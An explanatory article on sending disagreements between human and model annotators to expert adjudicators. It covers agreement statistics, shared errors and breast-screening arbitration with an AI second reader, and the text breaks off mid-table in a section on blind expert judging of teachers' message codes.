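# Routing Disagreements Between Human and Model Coders to Expert Adjudication

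## What an expert adjudicator does in a hybrid annotation pipeline

Annotation means labeling material, such as marking a comment as abusive or harmless, or a scan as suspicious or clear. Researchers use the labels to train and test AI models and to count things in collections too large for anyone to read. A coder, or annotator, is a person or model that assigns labels by following written instructions. In a hybrid pipeline, people and models label the same material, and an expert adjudicator decides the final label only for items where the coders disagree or a model is unsure. Project leaders hope to get close to expert quality with a fraction of the expert hours that labeling everything would take.

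Two related practices use some of the same methods. In active learning, an algorithm repeatedly picks the unlabelled items that should be most useful for training a model, and a person labels them. Human-in-the-loop labelling covers any process in which a model does part of the labelling and people supply, check or correct the rest, often by reviewing the model's suggestions.

### Double coding, kappa and adjudication among people

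Adjudication is older than language models and easiest to follow where only people do the coding. In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests whether AI tutors help students learn or do the thinking for them. Each item is a student's question or a short dialogue that is meant to provoke one of eleven kinds of bad tutoring. A model generated the items, and people then had to check that each fitted its assigned kind.

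The human coders worked from a codebook of written rules and definitions for the eleven categories, with three worked examples of each: one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe, and one borderline. Before starting, they labelled a pilot batch, discussed their disagreements, and had to match at least 80% of the labels the team considered correct.

They also used double coding, in which two or more coders label the same item independently, so that one coder's slip shows up as a disagreement. In the last of three stages, 24 crowd workers judged whether items were aligned with their category, not aligned, or unsure, with three workers to an item. Two matching answers settled the label. One student question read "Can you check if my reasoning is correct?"; two workers rejected its assigned category, one accepted it, and the item went down as not aligned without any expert seeing it. Only when the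 three workers gave three different answers did a senior researcher in the learning sciences decide. That happened on 152 of 3,600 items, or 4.2%. (The counts do not quite fit together. Twenty-four workers with 150 items each produce 3,600 labels, enough for only 1,200 items at three labels apiece, and 152 of 1,200 would be nearer 13%.)

Besides breaking ties, an expert adjudicator can remove an item or record that the categories do not separate it cleanly. The senior researcher reviewed 57 items that had passed the first stage as valid questions but failed the second as misaligned. The team then removed 21 of them and kept the other 36, flagged as straddling categories.

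Before adjudication a team usually measures how well its coders agree. The raw percentage misleads when one label is much commoner than the other, because two coders who both say "no" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the two coders agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Suppose two coders read 100 comments and each marks 20 as abusive. They agree on 12 abusive comments and 72 harmless ones, so Pₒ is 0.84. Pₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. If each had marked 50 comments as abusive, the same 16 disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.68.

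Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend chance correction to more than two coders. Raw agreement can be much higher than corrected agreement. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students, coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, they agreed on more than 85% of texts, but alpha stayed below 0.45.

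Low agreement often comes from a faulty codebook. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of the rules that developers write for AI coding agents, reports a pilot in which two model coders agreed on 78% of items, but the kappa was only 0.39. The models disagreed on cases the codebook didn't cover, such as a dependency that only a build file mentions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a vague codebook with clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. An adjudicator who individually settled cases that the codebook leaves unclear would be compensating for its gaps. Writing a good codebook is slow, though. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on Chinese policy documents in which three experts spent three months on the codebook, each labelling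 about 500 paragraphs a week and then comparing notes.

Published papers seldom describe expert adjudication. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 papers in natural language processing (NLP). Expert adjudication appeared in 1.8% of tasks from 2018 to 2021 and 2.2% from 2022 to 2025. Majority vote fell from 14.1% to 12.0%, and discussion to consensus rose from 3.0% to 5.5%. The category "none" covered 77.4% of tasks in the earlier period and 75.6% in the later one, but this overstates the neglect because it includes tasks that average the scores and tasks with a single coder, which leave nothing to adjudicate. The model matched the human reference labels on this field only about 80% of the time, so the small shifts between periods mean little, though reports of expert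 adjudication were rare in both.

### The hybrid version, step by step

In the hybrid version, a person and a model, or several models (a model panel), first label the items from the same codebook without seeing each other's answers. Nakamura and colleagues skipped the usual calibration meetings so that the human coders would not have information that was missing from the models' instructions.

A program compares the labels, and the team has to decide which differences count. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student course evaluations, had two model judges record whether each study contained each of 38 pieces of information. The judges disagreed only if they gave different answers about whether the information was there, regardless of differences in wording, reasoning or confidence. They disagreed on 1,521 of 15,998 answers,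 or 9.5%.

Some projects add a second pass, such as a discussion, a vote, or another model, before sending disagreements to an expert. The course-evaluation review sent its 1,521 disagreements to another model acting as judge, which returned an answer for 1,519, while a human reviewer focused on codebook edge cases. A disagreement that remains after a second pass is called persistent. The second pass shortens the expert's queue, but it lets a model make the final decision on most disputes.

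Routing determines which items go to the expert and which keep their current label. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), which concerns clinical trial documents, a model adjudicates first. Its low-confidence rulings go to human experts, along with a random sample of items to check the model adjudicator.

The expert reads the item, usually with the codebook and the competing labels at hand. In blind adjudication, the expert does not know which label came from a person and which from a model. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for historical documents, shows its human jury two conflicting outputs instead of one suggestion to accept or reject. This is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to favor a suggested label seen before deciding.

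The final dataset combines the expert's labels with the labels the first coders agreed on. The agreed items are usually by far the larger group, and no expert has looked at them. Teams often use the whole set as reference labels for scoring other coders and models.

### Three signals for routing

The oldest signal is a disagreement between a person and a model. In the literature review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a model screened papers by title and abstract, and a second coder who could not see its decisions recoded a random 322 of them. The two agreed on 91.4% (kappa 0.78), and the coder and the author discussed the disagreements. This signal requires a human label on every item it covers, so the project used it only on samples.

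Disagreement between models can be measured without human labels. He et al. use vote entropy. For each item, they sum −p log₂ p over the labels, where p is the share of models that chose a label, and divide by log₂ n, where n is the number of models. The score is 0 when all models agree and 1 when all differ. With six models, a five-to-one split scores about 0.25 and a three-to-three split about 0.39. There is decent evidence that such splits mark hard items. Nakamura et al. ran 13 models and used a similar measure that ranges from 0 to 0.5. In the seven studies with higher agreement among human coders, it averaged 0.075 on texts where all three coders agreed and 0.250 on texts where they did not.

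The third signal is the model's stated confidence. The model gives a confidence score with each label, and items with low scores go to a person. *Double Triangle Annotation* calls this the dominant hybrid strategy. It is also the one that depends most on the model and task. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports an empathy task on which a model gave 78% of items a confidence of 0.9 or more. Its accuracy on those items was 0.383, barely above the 0.371 for the whole task. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) reports that GPT-4o never stated a confidence above 0.9, so a threshold set there would have sent every label to a person. On the same material, Claude Opus's confidence scores did separate good labels from bad.

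Repeatedly asking a model the same question is not a safe substitute for expert adjudication. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, now an old model, answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. In 77% of cases, at least four fifths of the answers matched, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

### What agreement hides

Routing by disagreement relies on the coders making different mistakes. If they agree on a wrong label, the item never reaches the expert and the error stays in the data.

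Suppose a person and a model each label the same 10,000 yes/no items, and an expert rules on their disagreements. Each coder mislabels 10% of the items, their errors are independent, and the expert is right 95% of the time. Both coders are then wrong on 100 items (10% of 10%), and each is wrong alone on 900. The expert reads the 1,800 disagreements and gets 90 of them wrong. The expert never sees the 100 items that both coders mislabeled, so the final dataset holds 190 wrong labels.

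Suppose both coders are wrong on the same 500 items. Each still mislabels 1,000, so each is wrong alone on 500. The expert reads the 1,000 items they disagree on and gets 50 wrong, so the final dataset has 550 wrong labels.

| Items both coders get wrong | Items the expert reads | Expert's mistakes | Wrong labels at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (independent errors) | 1,800 | 90 | 190 (1.9%) |
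| 500 | 1,000 | 50 | 550 (5.5%) |
| 1,000 (identical errors) | 0 | 0 | 1,000 (10%) |

For every 100 additional shared errors, the expert reviews 200 fewer items and the pipeline produces 90 more wrong labels. An expert who read all 10,000 items would get 500 wrong. If the coders' errors are independent, the pipeline gets fewer wrong than that, and the expert reads less than a fifth of the items. With 500 shared errors, the pipeline does slightly worse than the expert working alone.

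A project manager who saw only the disagreement rate would prefer the second case, where the rate falls from 18% to 10%. A low disagreement rate can mean either that the coders are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. Kappa has the same problem because it corrects for chance agreement but not for shared errors. If half the items are truly "yes" and the errors are split evenly between "yes" and "no" items, kappa rises from 0.64 to 0.80.

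Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general relation. If two coders have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

share of items both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

In the second case above, ρ is about 0.44. Dividing the joint error by the smaller of the two error rates gives the fraction of the better coder's mistakes that never show up as disagreement. This fraction is a tenth in the first case and half in the second.

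Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and found an average error correlation of about 0.25 between their text answers. If the person and the model in the example had errors that correlated this strongly, the expert would read 1,350 items and about 3.9% of the final labels would be wrong. In one of their set-ups, pairing models from different developers' families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. Using better models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

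In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, even though they could have disagreed by picking different wrong options. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Voting discards a correct answer that only one model gives. Sending every item with any dissent to an expert would put that answer in front of the expert, but it would also make the queue much longer.

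These measurements compare models with each other. The evidence for a person paired with a model is less direct but consistent with them. Nakamura and colleagues held out one human coder at a time and checked the models against that coder. In the more reliable studies, agreement averaged about 0.89 on texts where the other two people agreed and 0.66 where they did not, so people and models have trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguity in the text or the codebook than to error, and they object to giving the human label precedence by default. On that view, some items have no single right answer, and the adjudicator's label is a ruling on how to apply the codebook. The example above assumes that every item has a right answer and that the expert stays 95% accurate on the disputed items, which are likely to be the hardest. At 80% accuracy, the final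 error rates become 4.6% and 7%.

A pipeline can catch some shared errors without an expert. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share a mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be, and the check misses the error. To find such errors, someone has to label a random sample of the agreed items, called an audit sample, and count the mistakes.

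## Breast screening: arbitrating between a radiologist and an AI reader

An audit sample takes expert time, and the expert who labels it can be wrong. In breast screening, follow-up care provides much of the checking. If a woman had cancer when she was screened, doctors will usually find out through a biopsy within weeks, symptoms a year or two later, or her next screen. Researchers can therefore have people and an AI judge old mammograms (breast X-rays) and score every judgement against what later happened to the woman, including when all the readers agreed.

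### Two readers and a panel

The NHS Breast Screening Programme in Britain invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers, who may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, each decide whether to recall the woman for more tests or return her to routine screening. In annotation terms, they are coders choosing between two labels. England's official guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (2024), requires this double reading. Its term for adjudication is arbitration, in which a third reader or a small panel makes the final decision.

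Each local service chooses which cases go to arbitration. Some send only those on which the two readers disagree. Others also send cases where both readers want a recall, often to lower a high recall rate. Mammograms that both readers pass normally go no further, so, according to the guidance, "the arbitrator cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading". Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the service recalls. The arbitrator can wrongly dismiss a cancer that a reader flagged but cannot find one that both readers missed. Arbitration can raise specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the service does not recall.

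*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with an AI as the second reader. The team drew the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, mostly from 2016. The AI was a Google mammography system, and some of the paper's authors were Google employees. The system could not handle 4,354 of the women, mainly because they had implants or did not have the standard four images. The team excluded another 44 because their clinical records were unclear, leaving 45,602.

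For each woman, the team compared two workflows. One used the two human readers' original decisions. The other kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. The team then applied each centre's routing rule. Centre 1 sent only disagreements to arbitration, while centre 2 sent every case in which either reader wanted to recall the woman.

Earlier studies had mostly simulated the arbitration. In this one, 22 accredited readers working in pairs carried out 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 for the two-human workflow and 5,283 for the workflow with the AI. The same woman's case could be arbitrated in both. The pair first looked at the current mammogram and the previous one, if any. Then they saw the first reader's notes, together with either the second reader's notes or a copy of the images on which the AI had drawn boxes around suspicious areas. They did not see how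 confident the AI was. Blinding adjudicators is easy when the labels are codes in a spreadsheet, but it was impossible here because the boxes revealed which reader was the AI.

The team counted a woman as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months of the mammogram, which allows for the three years between screens plus some delay. Of the 723 women who met this definition, 352 had cancers found at the original screen. Another 136 had interval cancers, which were diagnosed from symptoms before the next screen, and 235 had cancers found at the next screen.

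### Fewer readings, more arbitrations

Replacing the second reader halved the number of ordinary readings, as it had to. It also sent many more women to arbitration.

| | Centre 1 (disagreements only) | Centre 2 (every recall) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings, two humans | 46,038 | 45,166 | 91,204 |
| Readings, human and AI | 23,019 | 22,583 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations, two humans | 891 | 2,558 | 3,449 |
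| Arbitrations, human and AI | 2,158 | 3,125 | 5,283 |
| Change in arbitrations | +142% | +22% | +53% |
| Published saving in reading time | 36% | 44% | 40% |
| Saving with all arbitration counted | 33% | 34% | 34% |

The routing rule explains much of the gap between +142% and +22%. Centre 2's panels already reviewed everyone whom either human reader wanted to recall, so their queue was already long. Centre 1's panels reviewed only disagreements, and its two human readers seldom disagreed. One likely reason is that the second reader, as at centre 2, could see the first reader's decision and could have anchored on it. The AI did not see that decision. At centre 1, it differed from the first reader on 9.4% of women, compared with 3.9% for the second human reader.

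The last two rows of the table need explaining. Warren and colleagues assumed that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. Their 40% follows from this sum:

(45,602 − 5 × 1,834) / 91,204 = 0.40

The AI workflow saves 45,602 readings but adds 1,834 arbitrations. The denominator of 91,204 counts only the ordinary readings in the two-human workflow and omits its 3,449 arbitrations, which add 17,245 readings at five readings each. Including them makes the net saving 36,432 out of 108,449 readings, or 33.6%. This correction lowers the saving most at centre 2, which already did the most arbitration, and nearly removes the difference between the centres. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own summary of the work, still gives the saving as 36–44%.

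The published figures also leave out women whose mammograms the AI could not read, who would still need two human readers. Counting their readings reduces the saving to about 31%.

A companion study that counted everything from the start got much the same answer. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the same AI on mammograms from five screening services, including the two in London. They estimated that it would cut reader time by 32.1% and increase arbitration readings by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. They modelled the arbitration load and did not have anyone arbitrate. This study is also the source of the assumption that an arbitration equals five readings, which is based on a 2005 British study in which an arbitration took 132 seconds on average and a single reading took 25.

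If arbitration took each member of the pair as long as five readings, rather than taking that long for the pair together, Warren and colleagues' saving would fall to about 22%. It would not disappear until an arbitration took as long as 25 readings. The total saving is therefore fairly safe, though smaller than reported.

On the five-to-one assumption, arbitration rises from 16% of all reading time to 37%. Arbitrators are also harder to find than ordinary readers. Under the guidance, a single arbitrator or panel leader should work at consultant level and ideally have two years' experience in breast screening. Kelly and colleagues note that some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration. Such a service could cut its total hours by a third and still give its senior staff more work, whereas most annotation projects want routing to reduce their experts' work.

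The size of the queue is also hard to predict because it depends on the AI's threshold, the score above which it recommends a recall. Kelly and colleagues set thresholds from 2016 data, then ran the AI at 12 live screening sites in 2023 and 2024 without letting it affect anyone's care. It recommended recalls for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Newer equipment was probably part of the reason the initial rates were so high. In the older data, the AI's recall rate was 10.9% on one newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% on its predecessor. If the AI's recommendations had counted, the panels would have had to handle the extra disagreements from those two weeks.

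The EDITH trial is due to include nearly 700,000 women and will test whether an AI can replace one of the two readers, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). Recruitment started in November 2026 at Cambridge, the first of 30 planned sites. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

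### What the panels did with the AI's recalls

After arbitration, the two workflows performed about equally well. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two humans, and specificity was 96.8% against 96.5%. Both sensitivities look poor only because more than half of the cancers were ones that the original screen had missed. Warren and colleagues had set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that the AI workflow was not worse by more than five percentage points, and it passed easily. (For specificity that was a very loose test. Two humans wrongly recalled 3.5% of healthy women, so a workflow that wrongly recalled 8% would have met the margin.)

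The table shows how the AI workflow reached that result. It gives the number of women whom at least one of the two readers wanted to recall ("before") and the number recalled after panel review ("after"), both calculated from the published percentages.

| | Women | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
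| Interval cancer | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancer found at the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All cancers | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| No cancer | 44,879 | about 3,900 | about 1,600 | about 5,300 | about 1,400 |

Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together flagged 70 more cancers than the two human readers did, but arbitration reduced the difference to nine. In the AI workflow, the arbitration panels raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which spared roughly 3,900 healthy women a recall. They also reduced sensitivity to interval cancers from 32.4% to 8.8%, and to cancers found at the next screen from 34.0% to 8.1%.

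Simulated arbitration can therefore mislead. Kelly and colleagues estimated that an AI second reader would raise cancer detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. They could model how many cancers reached the panel, but not how the panel would decide. In the London data, the number of cancers flagged before arbitration rose by a similar 17%, but the number recalled after it rose by less than 3%, which was not statistically significant.

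The first column of "before" figures also shows shared error. Two human readers both passed 320 of the 723 cancers, while a human and the AI both passed 250. At centre 1, the human pair disagreed least and both passed 158 cancers, compared with 121 for the human and the AI. Some of these tumours were surely too small to see at the time, or not yet there, so not all of the 320 were mistakes. Still, the extra disagreements with the AI included real cancers, and the panels discarded most of them.

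The panels' uneven record on the AI's recalls suggests more than a simple bias against it. Of the cancers that the original screen found, the AI flagged about 332, and the panels overruled it on only 13. Of the cancers that surfaced later, it flagged about 105, and they overruled it on 80, or 76%. It also flagged 3,124 women who had no cancer, and they overruled it on 2,307 of them, or 74%. The panels could therefore hardly distinguish cancers that the original screen had missed from false alarms, since they rejected the AI's recalls about equally often in both groups.

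That makes 93 correct recalls overruled in all. It would be too quick to call them 93 blunders. Expert radiologists and radiographers outside the study had marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, in 84 of the 93 cases:

- In 36 the AI had marked the wrong place. It was right about the woman but wrong about the reason, and a panel that looked inside the box and saw nothing suspicious had no good ground for a recall.
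- In 24 it had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20 it had marked the cancer in at least one view but had also drawn boxes elsewhere.
- In the remaining four the woman had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one of them.

Some of the AI's correct recalls must have been luck. It flagged 7% of healthy women, and at that rate it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 later cancers without detecting anything.

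Other details suggest that the way the AI presented its evidence also mattered. The overruled cancer cases had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for cancer cases in general. About three quarters of them had an earlier mammogram available, compared with half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI workflow. The AI does not use earlier images, and a radiologist who sees that a spot has not changed in three years has a decent reason to be less concerned. Twelve of the 21 arbiters who answered a survey considered the AI unreliable where earlier images existed. Only one of the 22 arbiters had used AI before. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value with each box, letting the AI use earlier images and giving arbiters feedback on how its recalls turned out.

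The panels also had reason to be cautious. Accepting all of the AI's overruled recalls would have caught 93 more cancers but also recalled another 2,307 healthy women, about 25 for each cancer. The recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to roughly 9%. Panels were strict with human readers too, upholding 21 of the 51 recalls the two humans had made for cancers that surfaced later.

Evidence from live screening suggests that experts discount an AI's flags too much. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and radiologists discussed the flagged ones. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone, 22% had cancer, against 3.4% of those recalled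 on one radiologist's flag. So for every thousand women discussed, AI-only flags led to about 46 recalls and 10 detected cancers, while flags from one radiologist led to about 142 recalls and 5 detected cancers. Any further women recalled on the AI's flag alone might have been less likely to have cancer than those already recalled, but the gap is wide enough that radiologists probably should have recalled more of them.

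### A reference that starts with a human recall

Before arbitration, the two human readers scored 100% on cancers found at the original screen. This score doesn't measure their skill, because a cancer is in that group only if a human reader recalled the woman and a biopsy confirmed it. A cancer that both readers missed falls into another group. The AI workflow scored 99.1% because it missed three cancers that only the second human had caught, and at best it could have matched the human readers on this group.

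A study that counted only these 352 cancers would therefore favour the human coder. It would also count each of the 124 later cancers flagged in the AI workflow as a false alarm, even though the AI was right. The 39 months of follow-up correct much of this bias by adding 371 cancers that the original readers or the panel had not caught. Benchmarks have the opposite bias when a model helped write their reference labels.

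They don't repair all of it. If a tumour that the AI marked grew so slowly that nobody found it within 39 months, the AI's decision to recall the woman still counts as a mistake. The AI's flags did not lead to any biopsies in 2016, so the team had to infer from a later diagnosis that a tumour was there at the time.

The same group of cancers provides a rare measure of how often the adjudicators are wrong. The original service had recalled all 352 women and found their cancers. Given the same two human opinions, the study's panels cleared 26 of the women, or 7.4%. They cleared 18 of 183 at centre 2, where even agreed recalls went to a panel, and 8 of 169 at centre 1, where agreed recalls bypassed the panel. Sending agreed recalls to experts gives them more chances to remove false alarms, but also more chances to dismiss real cancers. The arbiters worked outside their normal hours on cases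 where no patient's care depended on their decisions, so they may do better in a clinic.

### Telling the second reader that the first was an AI

A French team tested whether experts treat a judgement differently when they know it came from an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. The first reading came at random from either a commercial AI or one of five other radiologists. Whether the second reader was told the source was also decided at random. All first readings appeared as the same kind of box on the image, so their format did not reveal the source. The second reader's decision was final, and there was no panel.

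Second readers corrected the first reader in 13.6% of cases when they did not know who had read first, and in 19.1% when they did. The paper defines this rate as the proportion of cases in which the second reader corrected the first reader's error, which is easy to misread as a share of errors. The percentages match 60 and 84 corrections out of 440 readings each, and 440 is the expected number of AI-first readings in each group, with or without disclosure. They are therefore most likely shares of all AI-first readings, including the many where the AI was right. The share of errors corrected was much higher. Over the whole experiment, second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors.

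Nearly all the corrections removed false alarms. The team had set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, which left its specificity much lower than theirs, at 71.5% against 84.5%. Knowing that a box came from the AI probably made the second reader quicker to dismiss it, which was usually correct. The extra scrutiny did not make up for the AI's lower specificity. Final decisions were correct in 80.8% of readings when the AI went first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

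The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, and in all 13 cases the first reader was the AI rather than a radiologist. The second reader knew about the AI in seven of these cases and didn't in six, so disclosure does not seem to have caused the dismissals, although 13 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. Another possible explanation is that the AI marked fainter or more awkwardly placed lesions, or boxed them badly. Most of the 13 were small masses or subtle asymmetries.

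These correction rates would not carry over to a screening clinic. More than a third of the women in the experiment had cancer, compared with well under one in a hundred in ordinary screening, and a reader who keeps finding cancers will look harder. The readers also had no earlier mammograms to compare. The comparison between knowing and not knowing which opinion was the AI's is sounder, because each reader's cases were randomly assigned to the two conditions. Warren and colleagues could not make that comparison in London, where every panel knew which opinion was the AI's, so we can't tell from their data how many of the 93 overruled cancers a blind panel would have recalled.

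## Coding teachers' messages: a blind expert judges human and model codes

In breast screening, a biopsy or later diagnosis eventually shows which reader was right. Most annotated text has no such check. If one coder thinks a teacher was asking a chatbot for help with struggling students and another disagrees, no later event will settle it. The project can only ask another person, who may be no more right than the first two coders.

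In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Alex Liu and colleagues at the University of Washington and the company Colleague AI had an expert judge codes without knowing which came from people and which from models. The data were 2,560 messages that schoolteachers and other educators sent to an AI platform between June 2025 and June 2026. The codebook has 72 codes for what a message is about, such as *Grading*, *Unit Planning* and *Tiered Scaffolding* (giving students support at different levels). A coder can give a message several codes or none, and the human coders averaged about 1.5 per message. Some codes follow from the wording, but others depend on the teacher's goal, which the message may not state.

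Three people with training in education coded the messages after three rounds of calibration, in which they discussed borderline cases and wrote a shared protocol. They also wrote the code definitions used in the models' instructions. The paper says that all three coded the whole collection, but it measures human agreement on only 284 messages coded by more than one person, so most messages probably had a single human coder.

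The five models were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o, which was an old model by then. Each received the full codebook and one message at a time.

### Overlap between code sets

With 72 codes and only one or two in use, any two coders will agree on nearly everything they leave out. The team therefore used Jaccard similarity, which ignores codes that neither coder assigned. For two sets of codes A and B,

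J(A, B) = (codes in both sets) / (codes in either set)

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot to mark an essay and comment on it. A person assigns *Grading* and *Generate Feedback to Students*, and a model assigns *Grading* and *Learning Standards Alignment*. They share one of the three codes they used between them, so the similarity is 1/3. Raw agreement would be 97%, because they made the same decision on 70 of the 72 codes.

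The average similarity was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. If two coders each assigned 100 codes, they would share about 68 at a similarity of 0.52 and about 46 at 0.30. Most studies of model coding stop at this comparison, and a team that did so here would have concluded that the models were clearly worse than people.

The models also agreed with one another, with agreement between pairs ranging from 0.37 to 0.68. People and models seem to have formed two groups with different coding habits, and the people had made theirs more alike over three rounds of calibration. The gap in agreement measures how much the groups differ, but not which one reads the messages better.

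### The expert's choices

The expert had a doctorate in education and had taught in schools, and took no part in the original coding. Liu and colleagues drew 855 pairs of code sets, with both sets in a pair belonging to the same message, and showed them in random order without their sources. The expert could prefer one set, call both adequate or call neither adequate. In 555 pairs a person faced a model, in 210 a model faced another model, and in 85 a person faced another person. (Five more pairs covered rare codes.)

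The expert picked a winner in 515 pairs that compared a person's code with a model's. The person's code won 265 (51.5%) and the model's won 250 (48.5%). The 95% confidence interval for the human share is 47.0% to 55.9%, so either side could have a modest advantage, but the result is far from what one would expect from 0.30 against 0.52.

Blinding matters because people judge the same work differently depending on who they think made it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave 556 people pairs of passages, one by Raymond Queneau in translation and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. People chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Labels affected thirteen AI models much more, with their choice of the AI's passage rising from 29.8% under correct labels to 64.1% under swapped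 ones, so a project that uses a model as adjudicator has even more reason to hide the sources. This bias is probably weaker when judges apply a codebook than when they judge literary style.

However, the blinding may have been incomplete. GPT-4o assigned no code to 40.7% of messages, compared with 2.2% for the human coders, so an expert who noticed a run of empty code sets could have guessed that they came from the model.

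The near-even split hides large differences between models:

| Model | Overlap with people (Jaccard) | Pairs with a winner | Expert preferred the model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 102 | 58.8% | 48.6–68.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 102 | 57.8% | 47.7–67.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 106 | 49.1% | 39.2–59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 103 | 39.8% | 30.3–49.9% |
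| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 102 | 37.3% | 27.9–47.4% |

Only the last two intervals exclude 50%, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing five models. But a single test of whether all five share the same win rate gives a p-value of about 0.003, so at least some of the differences between models are real. The even split is therefore an average that depends on which five models the team chose. GPT-4o and Haiku together won 39% of their pairs, while the other three models won 55%.

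The three models whose codes overlapped most with the human coders' codes were also the three that the expert liked best. Agreement with human coders was a fair guide to which models were weak, at least among these five, but it was misleading about whether the models as a group coded worse than people.

To put all eight coders on one scale, the team fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each coder a score s so that

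probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Claude Opus scored 0.351, the best human coder 0.288 and GPT-4o −0.524. Opus would therefore beat the best person about 52% of the time and GPT-4o about 71% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini Flash scored above two of the three people. The paper emphasizes that the gap between the best and worst models is fourteen times the gap between the best model and the best person. It would be fairer to compare the gap between models with the gap between the best and worst people. In comparisons between two people, the three coders won 53.6%, 48.2% and 48.1% of their decided pairs, which suggests a narrow range, though it rests on at most 85 pairs.

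The expert in this study compared code sets but did not write final ones. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark on verifying claims made in peer reviews, used the same kind of blinding for adjudication. Two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 800 claims. Where they disagreed, a person saw both labels in random order without the models' names, and could pick one or write a third. The person upheld GPT-5-mini in about 49% of the disputes, upheld Claude Sonnet in about 41%, and rejected both in about 10%. An adjudicator who had to choose between the two labels would have mislabelled the claims in that last group.

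### Four patterns among the codes

When the expert prefers one set to another, the choice also counts for or against each code that appears in only one of them. Liu and colleagues call such codes contested. For each code, they worked out how often the expert endorsed a contested use by a person and how often a contested use by a model. They found four patterns:

| Example code | Overlap (Jaccard) | Endorsed when a person used it | Endorsed when a model used it |
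|---|---|---|---|
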